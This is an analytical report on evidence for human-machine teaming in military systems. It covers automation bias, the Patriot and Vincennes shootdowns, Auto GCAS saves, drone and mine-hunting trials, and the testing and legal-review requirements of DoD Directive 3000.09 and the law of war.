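The Air Force wants people and software to work together, so their combined performance matters more than that of either alone. The largest body of evidence on this comes from civilian experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from over 100 experiments to test whether the team did better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

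They measured the difference with *Hedges' g*, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{average team score} - \text{average score of the better one alone}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

On average, the human-machine teams scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the human or machine working alone, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39 below. If the better one alone averages 80 points and scores have a standard deviation of 10, the team averages 77.7. This loss is small, but it contradicts the common assumption that adding a human to a machine combines the strengths of both. Such a team can still do better than its weaker member.

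Teams of people and AI beat either one alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reviews this work, adds that teaming reduced performance on decision tasks but improved it on content creation. It also notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

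A newer analysis suggests that the loss persists. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents search for papers, extract the results and update the calculation with very little human involvement. The system's average estimate is −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps considerably with the earlier one, so the difference is not good evidence that the loss has grown. Both analyses find a loss, but they may share many studies, and the AI agents could misread papers in ways nobody has checked.

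A simple calculation shows how the pattern can arise. Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no judgements and is right with probability $a$. An operator accepts a share $r$ of its right answers and reverses a share $s$ of its wrong ones. The team is then right with probability

$$ar + (1-a)s.$$

In an invented example, an operator is right 72 per cent of the time alone, and when working with a machine accepts 95 per cent of its right answers and reverses 30 per cent of its wrong ones. With a machine that is right 70 per cent of the time, the team is right 75.5 per cent of the time, which is better than either alone. But with a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, the team is right only 88.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than the machine alone. The operator behaves the same way in both cases, but the better machine gives fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to reverse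 by mistake. Once the machine's accuracy passes about 86 per cent, the team is less accurate than the machine alone.

A unit that improves its software may therefore need to change the operator's job too, for instance by having the operator judge only the cases the machine refers. The split between decisions and content also fits the DASH results. Drafting a plan resembles creating content, while approving a target is a decision, so evidence that AI helps with drafting plans should not count as evidence that it helps with approving targets.

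Adding a human operator may not help when the machine meets something unfamiliar. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested human-AI teams on out-of-distribution examples in three challenging tasks and found that they did no better than the AI alone. Three tasks are too few to settle the question, and trained military operators may do better. But a unit should test whether its operators can improve on the machine's performance outside its envelope before it relies on them to do so.

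### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, reduces the share of the machine's wrong answers that the operator reverses. If that share falls from 30 to 10 per cent in the example above, the accuracy of the team with the weaker machine drops from 75.5 to 69.5 per cent, which is worse than either the operator or the machine alone.

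To measure the bias, an experimenter has to give operators some wrong advice on purpose. One randomly chosen group judges a set of images without help, and another judges the same images with a machine's labels, some of which are wrong. If the unaided group misjudges 20 per cent of the images that were mislabelled for the aided group, and the aided group misjudges 45 per cent of them, the wrong labels caused an extra 25 percentage points of error. Without the unaided group, the experimenter could not tell whether the labels misled people or the images were hard.

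The public accounts of the DASH experiments report how many of the tools' plans were bad, but not how often battle managers would have approved a bad one. The Air Force collected data on performance, workload and teamwork, so it may know more than it has published. The missing figure matters because Claude's safeguard against unviable plans was a human in the loop.

Trust is a poor substitute for that figure. Nguyen said her trust in the tools grew as she used them, and battle managers told DefenseScoop they felt more confident when the software gave reasons for its rankings. Confidence helps only if it rises more for good plans than for bad ones, and either kind can come with a persuasive reason. An experimenter could test this by attaching equally fluent explanations to valid and invalid plans and comparing how often people approve each.

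Operators can also reject a machine that would have helped. The War Zone reports that in DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits some years ago, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. An experiment that counts only over-reliance would miss such rejections, so the planted advice should include correct answers that look surprising.

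### What a scenario leaves out

A well-designed experiment can show that a tool caused an improvement, which a report from the field usually cannot, but the order of the trials matters. In MASH, one officer said that a week earlier a single task had taken his team up to an hour, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in the same time. Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice. The organisers could separate the effect of the tool from the effect of practice by having half the teams use the tool first and the other half start without it.

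The organisers of DASH could add some of the missing conditions. They already created time pressure, and they could also test crews at the end of a night shift to measure the effects of fatigue. They could give the planning tools real forecasts, including those for days when cloud covers the target. They could let an opposing team falsify some of the data, because the checked 20-page briefing is much more reliable than the reports a headquarters receives in war. Each addition would extend the results only to the kinds of fatigue, weather and deception that the organisers had thought of.

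Fear is harder to reproduce in an experiment than time pressure. A participant in Las Vegas can feel rushed, but a bad decision there kills nobody. The Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq believed missiles were coming at them, and no ethical experiment could put an operator in that position.

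## The field record: saves, accidents and failures in use

Field reports cover real danger, which experiments have to leave out, but nobody controls the conditions and few people record them all. The best evidence for automation comes from fighter aircraft, where software has pulled jets out of dives that their pilots had not noticed. Some of the worst failures, by both machines and people, have happened in air defence.

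### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a US fighter that is about to hit the ground. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map. According to the website Fighter Sweep, it continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with the shape of the ground. If a collision is imminent, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system starts this recovery "at the last instant".

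The software does not examine the pilot. It works out how much height a recovery needs, and an alert pilot would normally have pulled up before so little was left. For an aircraft diving at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$, the height lost in a pull-up of $n$ times gravity is roughly

$$h = \frac{v^2}{(n-1)\,g}\,(1-\cos\gamma).$$

In March 2021 an F-22 pilot practising dogfighting over the Pacific lost sight of the other aircraft and, while looking for it, flew into a 42-degree dive at about 800 mph. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Auto GCAS took over at 4,520 feet and that the jet came within 1,730 feet of the water, a loss of 2,790 feet. Assuming a 5 g pull, the formula gives a loss of about 2,750 feet. The close match is partly luck, since the formula ignores rolling and changes of speed. The jet was losing nearly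 800 feet a second, so a recovery that began two seconds later would have cleared the sea by about 160 feet, and one that began three seconds later would have been too late.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page is undated, so the total may now be higher. It attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to flying into the ground, and the laboratory, which helped develop the system, claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of those crashes. Air Combat Command reports that the software carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.2 per cent, and it applies only to the kinds of dive that the test pilots flew.

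Investigators disagree about what counts as a save. The Air Force Safety Center counts three in F-22s, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts one.

| F-22 incident | Auto GCAS acted at | Lowest point | Who recovered the jet | In Lockheed's count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, December 2016 | 1,540 ft above the sea | 1,430 ft | Pilot, after a warning | No |
| Alaska, June 2020 | 13,520 ft above sea level | About 2,600 ft above the ground | Software | Yes |
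| Pacific, March 2021 | 4,520 ft above the sea | 1,730 ft | Software | No |

Lockheed Martin follows a Pentagon safety office's analysis and says it lacked the data for its own usual one. The 2016 case is the least certain because the jet was falling at 9,400 feet a minute, which gave the pilot about ten seconds before hitting the water, and he or she might have noticed in time without the warning. In Alaska, the pilot had become disoriented in poor visibility and rolled the aircraft partly upside down.

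Two F-16 saves in 2020 are even clearer examples because the pilots had passed out under high g-forces and could not have started the recovery themselves. Popular Science reports that the software took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and that both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped to finish it.

When Popular Science reported on the F-22 incidents, about a third of F-16s still lacked Auto GCAS. The F-22 version uses a minimum altitude that the pilot sets instead of following the terrain, so a minimum set for the sea would be too low over mountains. On the other jets, an error in the satellite position or the map could make the software pull up too late or unnecessarily. However, Auto GCAS makes only one narrow judgement, and it is avoiding terrain rather than an adversary that might try to deceive it.

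### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software classifies radar tracks by features such as speed, height and flight path. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed they were the target. In April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

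The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several contributing causes. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The Patriot battery was working without its usual links to headquarters, so its crew lacked the wider air picture. The Tornado's identification equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had probably failed. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general and had barely covered false alarms. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited.

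A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with at least eight confirmed successes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same campaign. If each sortie passed through the view of ten Patriot radars (an invented figure), the system had 410,000 chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Shooting down two friendly aircraft would then be one fatal error in about 200,000 chances. But friendly aircraft were two of the 11 objects in these engagements, a high share because real threats were rare, as with the drone monitor's false alarms.

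The task force criticised a largely automatic operating method in which crews had learned to trust the software, and recommended that operators be more involved. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, argued that this helps only if the operators are expert enough to recognise a doubtful classification. A crew that accepts whatever the screen shows slows the system down without checking its classifications.

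More human control also carries risks. The crews could not have waited long for further evidence about the nine real missiles. In the Tornado's case, other information could have helped, because an anti-radiation missile normally comes from an aircraft and Iraq's air force stayed on the ground throughout the invasion. A headquarters that knew this could have told its batteries to treat an anti-radiation missile classification as doubtful and to hold fire unless a second radar confirmed it. That rule might have led to the loss of a radar and its crew if Iraqi aircraft had then appeared.

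### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai about seven minutes earlier. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter about to attack.

The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft correctly. The data showed it climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The large displays did not show altitude beside the aircraft's symbol, so an operator had to compare successive readings on a smaller screen, in the middle of a battle, to see whether it was climbing. An operator also associated the aircraft with an identification code used by Iranian military aircraft, although the airliner was transmitting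 a civilian one. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, was following the same aircraft and correctly judged that it was not a threat. But his crew was under less pressure because they were not fighting gunboats, so we can't tell how they would have done in the other ship's place.

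A computer is more reliable than a frightened person reading numbers at calculating whether an aircraft is climbing, and it can show the answer as an arrow. But Aegis should not have decided whether to fire, because its data included no direct evidence of what the pilot intended, and an attacking aircraft can also climb. It would have been better for Aegis to calculate the trend and clearly warn the captain that the crew's reports contradicted the recorded altitude, and for the captain to judge whether the aircraft was hostile.

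The Patriot crew should have doubted their machine more, and the *Vincennes* crew should have checked their ship's data more carefully. A general instruction to trust the machine, or to leave everything to people, would have made one of these errors more likely.

### Weather and onboard targeting in Ukraine

In November 2025, video from Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine, showed Russian soldiers entering through thick fog on motorcycles and in battered vehicles. The Ukrainian military said the Russians were using the weather to hide from drones. This is physically plausible, but a defender who is losing ground also has a reason to blame the weather rather than a problem such as a shortage of infantry. The reports do not give the visibility in metres, the number of drones in the air or the share of vehicles they missed, so they cannot establish the limits of a drone's operating envelope.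 They are better evidence that an attacker will choose conditions in which the defender's sensors work badly.

Ukrainian drone crews have also told journalists that cold shortens flights and that ice on propellers can bring small drones down. Both claims agree with the calculations for batteries and icing. They would be more useful to planners if the crews recorded the temperature, humidity, drone model and flight time for every flight, including those where the drone came back.

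There is even less public evidence about how drones choose their targets. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, an explosive drone that can search for a target. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. Just Security says it can operate where jamming blocks radio control, and that it can "reportedly" use AI to find, select and attack a target by itself. These descriptions of its capability do not establish that a V2U has chosen a target in combat without an operator's instruction.

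A 2021 UN report described the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to the operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputed this and said that a human operator carries out such strikes. If the drones had no data link, nobody was steering them at that moment, but an operator might have picked the targets before the link ended.

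In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, according to Just Security. The drones could then adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact. An investigator with only the wreckage could find the computer and perhaps the software, but would need the mission log to know who had chosen the target.

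### Mine-hunting craft before and after Hormuz

In 2025, the US Navy replaced its crewed minesweepers in the Middle East with littoral combat ships, which stay outside the minefield and send in helicopters and uncrewed craft. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) says in *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* that the Navy has supplied too little data on the mine-hunting package to determine whether it is effective. The Navy did not operationally test the package in fiscal year 2025. In 2016, it began using two of the helicopter systems without completing the usual tests. One detects mines with a laser, and the other destroys them.

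More is known about the uncrewed boat that tows a sweep, a device that sets off mines by imitating a ship's sound and magnetic field. DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)* calls it "not operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability. According to Military Times (2026), testers found it available only 29 per cent of the time. If breakdowns were independent, a commander with three such boats would have at least one ready 64 per cent of the time, and would need nine to reach 95 per cent.

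Defense Daily's *Navy Has Fixed UISS Reliability Issues In DOT&E Report* quotes a Navy official who said the Navy had dealt with the reliability problems. The test office still rated the boat unsuitable in its latest assessment, but it based that rating on its June 2022 report. Inside Defense adds that testing problems had prevented the Navy from collecting "substantial" amounts of performance data. A new trial could settle whether the boat is now reliable.

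The evidence on finding mines is thinner. Ethan Connell, a researcher at George Mason University, told Military Times that in clear water off southern California the systems sometimes reported more mines than were there and sometimes fewer. He gave no numbers from which to calculate a miss rate. He also said the equipment needs four hours of maintenance and about 90 minutes of calibration before a mission. The ship must keep the uncrewed boat in its line of sight, which limits how far into a minefield the boat can go. Several retired officers doubted that the package could match the old minesweepers, but Mike Sparks, who once commanded one, expected it to succeed and recalled similar doubts about his own ship.

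A large operational test followed within weeks, when the United States began clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026. US Central Command said underwater drones would join the work (DefenseScoop, 2026). Asia Today's Korean report *美해군, 호르무즈 해협 기뢰 제거에 해상 드론 투입* lists an uncrewed boat with the AQS-20 sonar and the underwater drones Kingfish and Knifefish. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) relays a Financial Times account that uncrewed craft searched the seabed with sonar, and then either divers attached explosive charges to suspected mines or robotic craft destroyed them.

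The underwater drones located more than 100 suspicious objects, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). In June, the International Maritime Organization had estimated the number of mines at about 80. Some of the objects may have been rocks, and the public reports do not say how many turned out to be mines. Comparing the count with the estimate therefore does not show how many mines the drones found or how many false alarms they raised.

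Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander, announced in late August that the Hormuz shipping lanes were clear of mines. In the statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, he credited Navy divers, SEALs and air power but did not mention the drones. Harney (2026) notes in *US Commander Declares Hormuz Shipping Lanes Are Mine-Free* that allies had doubted similar claims by President Trump. Maritime authorities said surveying continued throughout the strait, according to gCaptain's *Three Tanker Attacks Hit Hormuz as Saudi Oil Is Forced Back*. Iran had a reason to keep shipowners worried, and a senior official claimed only Tehran knew where all the mines were.

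Safe passages are useful but limited evidence. Axios quotes US officials as saying that more than 500 ships had used the southern channel in 30 days. Authorities had confirmed no mine strikes. Even if each passage were an independent trial, 500 without a strike would be compatible with a risk of up to 0.6 per cent per ship. At the 2025 average of 138 passages a day, a risk of 0.6 per cent would mean a strike on most days. The passages are not independent, since ships follow similar tracks and some mines may not explode until several ships have passed. An independent survey with a different sonar would reveal more about missed mines than another 500 safe passages through the same lane.

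### Uncrewed aircraft and accidents in trials

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates 16 of that year's 26 test programmes as fully adequate. The office was able to assess the suitability of 13 systems, which mainly means whether they are reliable, available and safe to use. It found three of them fully suitable, or 23 per cent, compared with 48 per cent over the previous nine years. These figures include crewed systems, and 13 is too few to show that weapons in general are getting worse. When the office approved test plans, it often complained that they did not cover enough environments, including arctic and tropical ones.

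The Navy's MQ-25, a carrier-based drone that will refuel fighters, shows how hard it can be to match evidence to the system in use. The Navy proposed to judge the drone's readiness for production partly on flights by a prototype with a different internal structure, fuel system and ground station. The test office rejected the proposal as inadequate. The first test aircraft of the newer design arrived in May 2025.

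Since July 2023 the Navy has fielded five new configurations of the MQ-4C Triton, a long-range surveillance drone, without operational tests of their effectiveness. The test office says the Triton's effectiveness at its main job, collecting radio and radar signals, remains unknown. It found the camera and radar imagery of an earlier configuration comparable to that of its predecessor, but does not know whether later changes affected the imagery.

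Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another hit its side, rode over the deck and fell back into the water. In an earlier accident, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. The Wall Street Journal later reported that more than a dozen drone boats had rejected their commands and shut down during another Navy exercise that year. They idled as a safety measure, which made them obstacles for other vessels.

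These accidents do not show that the boats are worse than crewed ones. Trials are supposed to expose faults, and a programme that reports no accidents may have avoided difficult conditions. A useful accident report would state the sea conditions, the software version, the hours without an accident, and what each boat did when its neighbour stopped.

### Missing comparisons

Public reports often omit how many times a system was used. Ten drones lost to ice is a loss rate of 10 per cent over 100 flights but 0.1 per cent over 10,000. The public count of Auto GCAS saves likewise omits needless takeovers and the hours that pilots flew without needing the software. Dramatic cases also attract attention, while an air-defence crew that correctly ignores a false classification may leave no public record.

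Some of the most relevant evidence is secret. The test office put its assessment of the Triton's newer configurations in a classified report, and Navy commanders may know far more about the Hormuz drones than outsiders do. A lack of published failures, or of published proof that a system works, is therefore only weak evidence about whether it does.

A source's interests affect how much weight its claims deserve. Lockheed Martin would benefit from a long list of saves, yet it claims fewer F-22 saves than the Air Force does, which makes its one confirmed case more convincing. The manufacturer of the Kargu-2 has a reason to deny that its drone acted alone. Its denial may still be true, but a mission log would be better evidence.

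The hardest fact to recover is what the other decision-maker would have done. We know part of the answer for Iran Air 655 from the *Sides*, and nearly all of it when a pilot was unconscious, but usually there is no comparable evidence. A unit could create this evidence by running the software silently while operators make the decisions, and storing both answers before either can influence the other. Suppose they disagree about 50 of 1,000 sonar contacts, each of which is either a mine or harmless. The unit needs to inspect only those 50 to learn which judge made fewer errors, because on the rest both were right or both were wrong. It should still sample the remaining 950 for mines that both missed. This is practical for objects that a diver can examine later, but much harder for a target that the unit has already destroyed.

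## What official rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing, limits on each attack and a role for human judgement. It does not require anyone to find out whether the machine or the operator judges better, so a unit that compares them does so by choice. The directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, but the duties to review new weapons and take precautions in attack come from the law of war.

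### Realistic testing and "sufficient confidence"

The directive requires testing, training and doctrine together to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes practicable countermeasures. Testers of a vehicle detector would have to try it against the netting, smoke and decoys that an opponent could realistically use, not only against parked trucks on a clear day. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which appears only when the parts of a system work together.

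The directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence". Showing with 90 per cent confidence that a weapon works at least 90 per cent of the time takes 22 trials without a failure, while 99 per cent confidence in at least 99 per cent reliability takes 459. Either standard would fit the wording. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, notes that the 2012 version used "ensure" and considers "sufficient confidence" weaker. It is weaker, although no tester can ensure that a weapon will not fail.

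Any threshold also depends on what counts as a failure. The directive aims to minimise "unintended engagements", meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The 2023 definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so it seems to leave a smaller gap than Human Rights Watch fears. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage" to such people or objects, and the group worries that the new wording leaves out a weapon that hits its intended target and harms civilians nearby. Either way, testers would need to record whether the weapon chose the right target and what stood near it.

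### Limits of time and area

The directive requires a weapon to complete each engagement within a time period, an area and other environmental limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must either end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the weapon can't get that input, so it must end the engagement.

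Time matters because vehicles keep entering the area after the commander last saw it. Suppose two civilian vehicles arrive every minute and the weapon mistakes 1 per cent of them for targets. The chance of at least one mistake is about 10 per cent after five minutes, when ten vehicles have arrived, and about 70 per cent after an hour, when 120 have. This assumes that the mistakes are independent and that the weapon searches throughout. To set a sensible time limit, the commander needs an estimate of the traffic as well as the weapon's error rate.

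A weapon can enforce limits on time and area with a clock and a position fix, unless the enemy falsifies the position. Limits on visibility or ground cover are harder to enforce because the weapon needs a monitor to detect when these conditions change, and such monitors miss some changes and raise false alarms.

### Retesting after a change

If a weapon is changed after its initial operational tests, it must be tested again to check that the changes have not weakened its critical safety features. The directive describes a weapon's behaviour using *operating states* and a *state transition matrix*, which sets out how the system can move from one state to another. A drone's states might include searching, attacking and returning. Suppose an update lets the drone resume its search after losing its link, when the old version always returned. The states are the same, but the drone can now move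 between them in a new way. This kind of change may require a new operational test of the whole system.

Even a weapon that hasn't changed may need retesting. Before a weapon is fielded, officials must check that someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, its data inputs and the way units use it.

Testers also have to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's AI with new data. Britain's military aviation regulator, by contrast, recommends a fixed model for early applications. The two approaches are compatible if engineers retrain the model at a base, test the new version and then keep that version fixed. But testing takes time, and a unit facing a new decoy will want the update before testers have tried it in every other condition.

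### Moving an approval to a new climate or terrain

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review, along with operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against equipment such as missiles and drones. Those exemptions probably cover naval guns and much of what a Patriot battery does, so a system like the one that killed three friendly airmen in 2003 might not need senior review. Exempt weapons still have to pass the ordinary tests.

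An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, intended surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Whether a new use needs a review therefore depends on how broadly officials wrote the approval. An approval for use against armoured vehicles in desert and open grassland clearly excludes a snow-covered forest, but one for use against armoured vehicles in Europe could still apply there, even if nobody has tested the detector in snow. Commanders have a separate duty to use weapons in a manner consistent with their testing. That should rule out using the weapon in the forest, but commanders would have to read the test report to know it hadn't been tested in snow.

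Some of the desert evidence would remain useful in the forest:

| Evidence from the desert | Use in a snow-covered forest |
|---|---|
| Effect of the warhead on a vehicle | Largely valid |
| Flight time | Recalculate for cold batteries and icing |
| Radio range | Recalculate from a terrain map, then check among trees |
| Vehicle detection | Repeat in local trials |
| Resistance to decoys | Repeat with the decoys and background expected there |

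A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 makes approvals for counter-drone systems easier to reuse. ExecutiveGov reports that when one service or agency has cleared a component, configuration, use case or test result, others must use its documents to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat. Once a system has passed a weapons safety review for a given configuration and use, the services may not review it again unless a material change has made it riskier, according to the official release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Required legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the necessary information.

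Neither account lists climate or terrain among the things that have to match. Moving a system from Arizona to Alaska might count as a material change, but an official would have to argue that it creates a new risk. Refusing a request also takes more explanation than granting one, because every refusal needs a signed justification. In a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

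Delay is risky because a base with no defence against drones isn't safe. But a system that fails in the cold may not protect the base either, and an interceptor that misses could fall on somebody's house. The memorandum allows conditional and time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. An official could use one to let the Alaskan base operate its system only above, say, −10 °C until the unit has finished some winter trials. That seems better than refusing the request or treating the Arizona tests as proof.

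### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define the phrase. Just Security reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not make clear what counts as appropriate or who decides.

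The diplomats had good reason to want a flexible standard. Operators defending a ship against a missile may have less time than they need to identify it, while a commander considering a strike on a parked truck may have an hour. A rule that demanded the same human role in both cases would work badly in one of them. But the directive gives no method for applying its standard. Officials could add one and keep the standard flexible, for example by comparing the operator's misses and false alarms with the machine's in each set of conditions. Without such a comparison, a machine could meet every requirement despite judging worse than the operator, provided officials found its risk acceptable, or fail despite judging better because its controls were confusing.

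Before a weapon is fielded, the senior officials verify that its interface, training and doctrine allow people to exercise judgement. The directive sets no minimum time for that judgement. A weapon could pass this check whether the operator had four seconds or four minutes to examine each target.

Britain's Ministry of Defence used similar language in a 2022 policy paper, rejecting weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That wording also lets the human role vary with conditions and leaves open how to decide which role is right.

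### American policy in 2026

The directive's wording may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. No public report of a finished update had appeared by 4 December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

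The memorandum distinguishes reliability, which is performance without failure "under given conditions", from robustness, which includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". In this report's terms, a robust system keeps working outside its design domain. Testers can check this for the conditions they think of, such as heavier fog than the developer declared, but not for every condition outside the domain. A robustness claim, like a reliability claim, therefore needs a list of the conditions tested.

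Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, it should help with retesting, because a supplier could not quietly replace the version that passed the trials.

EPIC, a privacy group, reads the memorandum as removing guardrails, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it as a more cautious stance. The text partly supports both readings, since it orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to test their AI rigorously.

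The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine points more clearly towards autonomy. Officials approved it in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg later obtained a copy. According to the Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, the doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

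None of this authorises a particular weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The existing directive does not forbid fully autonomous weapons, however, as Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) pointed out. The shift from initiating to monitoring would still give operators a job that people tend to do badly, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

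The Pentagon also wants an Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its planners promised in October that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that each theatre could choose its own mix, because the Pacific and Europe may need different equipment, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority for operational testing, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports. Trials in each theatre would fit the envelope to local conditions. But under the bill, a command with orders to field drones quickly would also judge whether they were ready, which is a reason to keep the independent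 test office involved.

### Weapons reviews and precautions in attack

The law of war imposes duties that a defence department cannot waive. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain has ratified the protocol. The United States has not, but the directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

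Lawyers reviewing a weapon that recognises its own targets need to know how often it is wrong in each set of conditions. Without an operating envelope, they can't tell in which circumstances its use would be unlawful. Reviewing a new rifle is simpler because they can assume that it will fire where the soldier points it in any weather.

Article 57 applies to each attack. Those who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected civilian harm is excessive.

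Suppose a weapon searches an area containing 5 military trucks and 50 civilian ones, and attacks every truck it classifies as military. Tests have produced these (invented) recognition rates:

| | Clear air | Haze |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks recognised | 90% | 60% |
| Civilian trucks mistaken for military | 1% | 8% |
| Expected attacks on military trucks | 4.5 | 3 |
| Expected attacks on civilian trucks | 0.5 | 4 |

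In haze, more than half of the attacks would hit civilian trucks. A legal review based only on clear-air trials would miss this, and a commander who knew the figures would have to wait or choose another weapon. If there were only 5 civilian trucks in the area, the expected number of attacks on them in haze would fall from 4 to 0.4, with the same weapon and weather. An envelope for lawful use therefore has to include the number of civilians nearby.

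"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so commanders need not know everything about a weapon. It seems harder to excuse ignorance of a limit that a few trials would have revealed. The duty to cancel an attack also creates a problem when a weapon loses its link. A commander who learns that a convoy is carrying refugees cannot recall a drone that no longer receives orders, and can only rely on the limits set before launch.

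### Unpredictable weapons and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to add rules to this law. In November 2026 it urged them to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others, according to Anews. In 2021 the ICRC had described unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

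On that definition, whether a weapon is unpredictable depends on the conditions in which a force uses it. The truck-hunting weapon above is predictable in clear air and haze, where testers have measured its errors, but unpredictable in snow, where nobody has tested it. A ban on unpredictable weapons would therefore also limit the use of otherwise lawful weapons outside tested conditions. It would still allow this weapon in haze, where its results are predictably terrible, but existing law on distinguishing civilian from military targets already covers that case.

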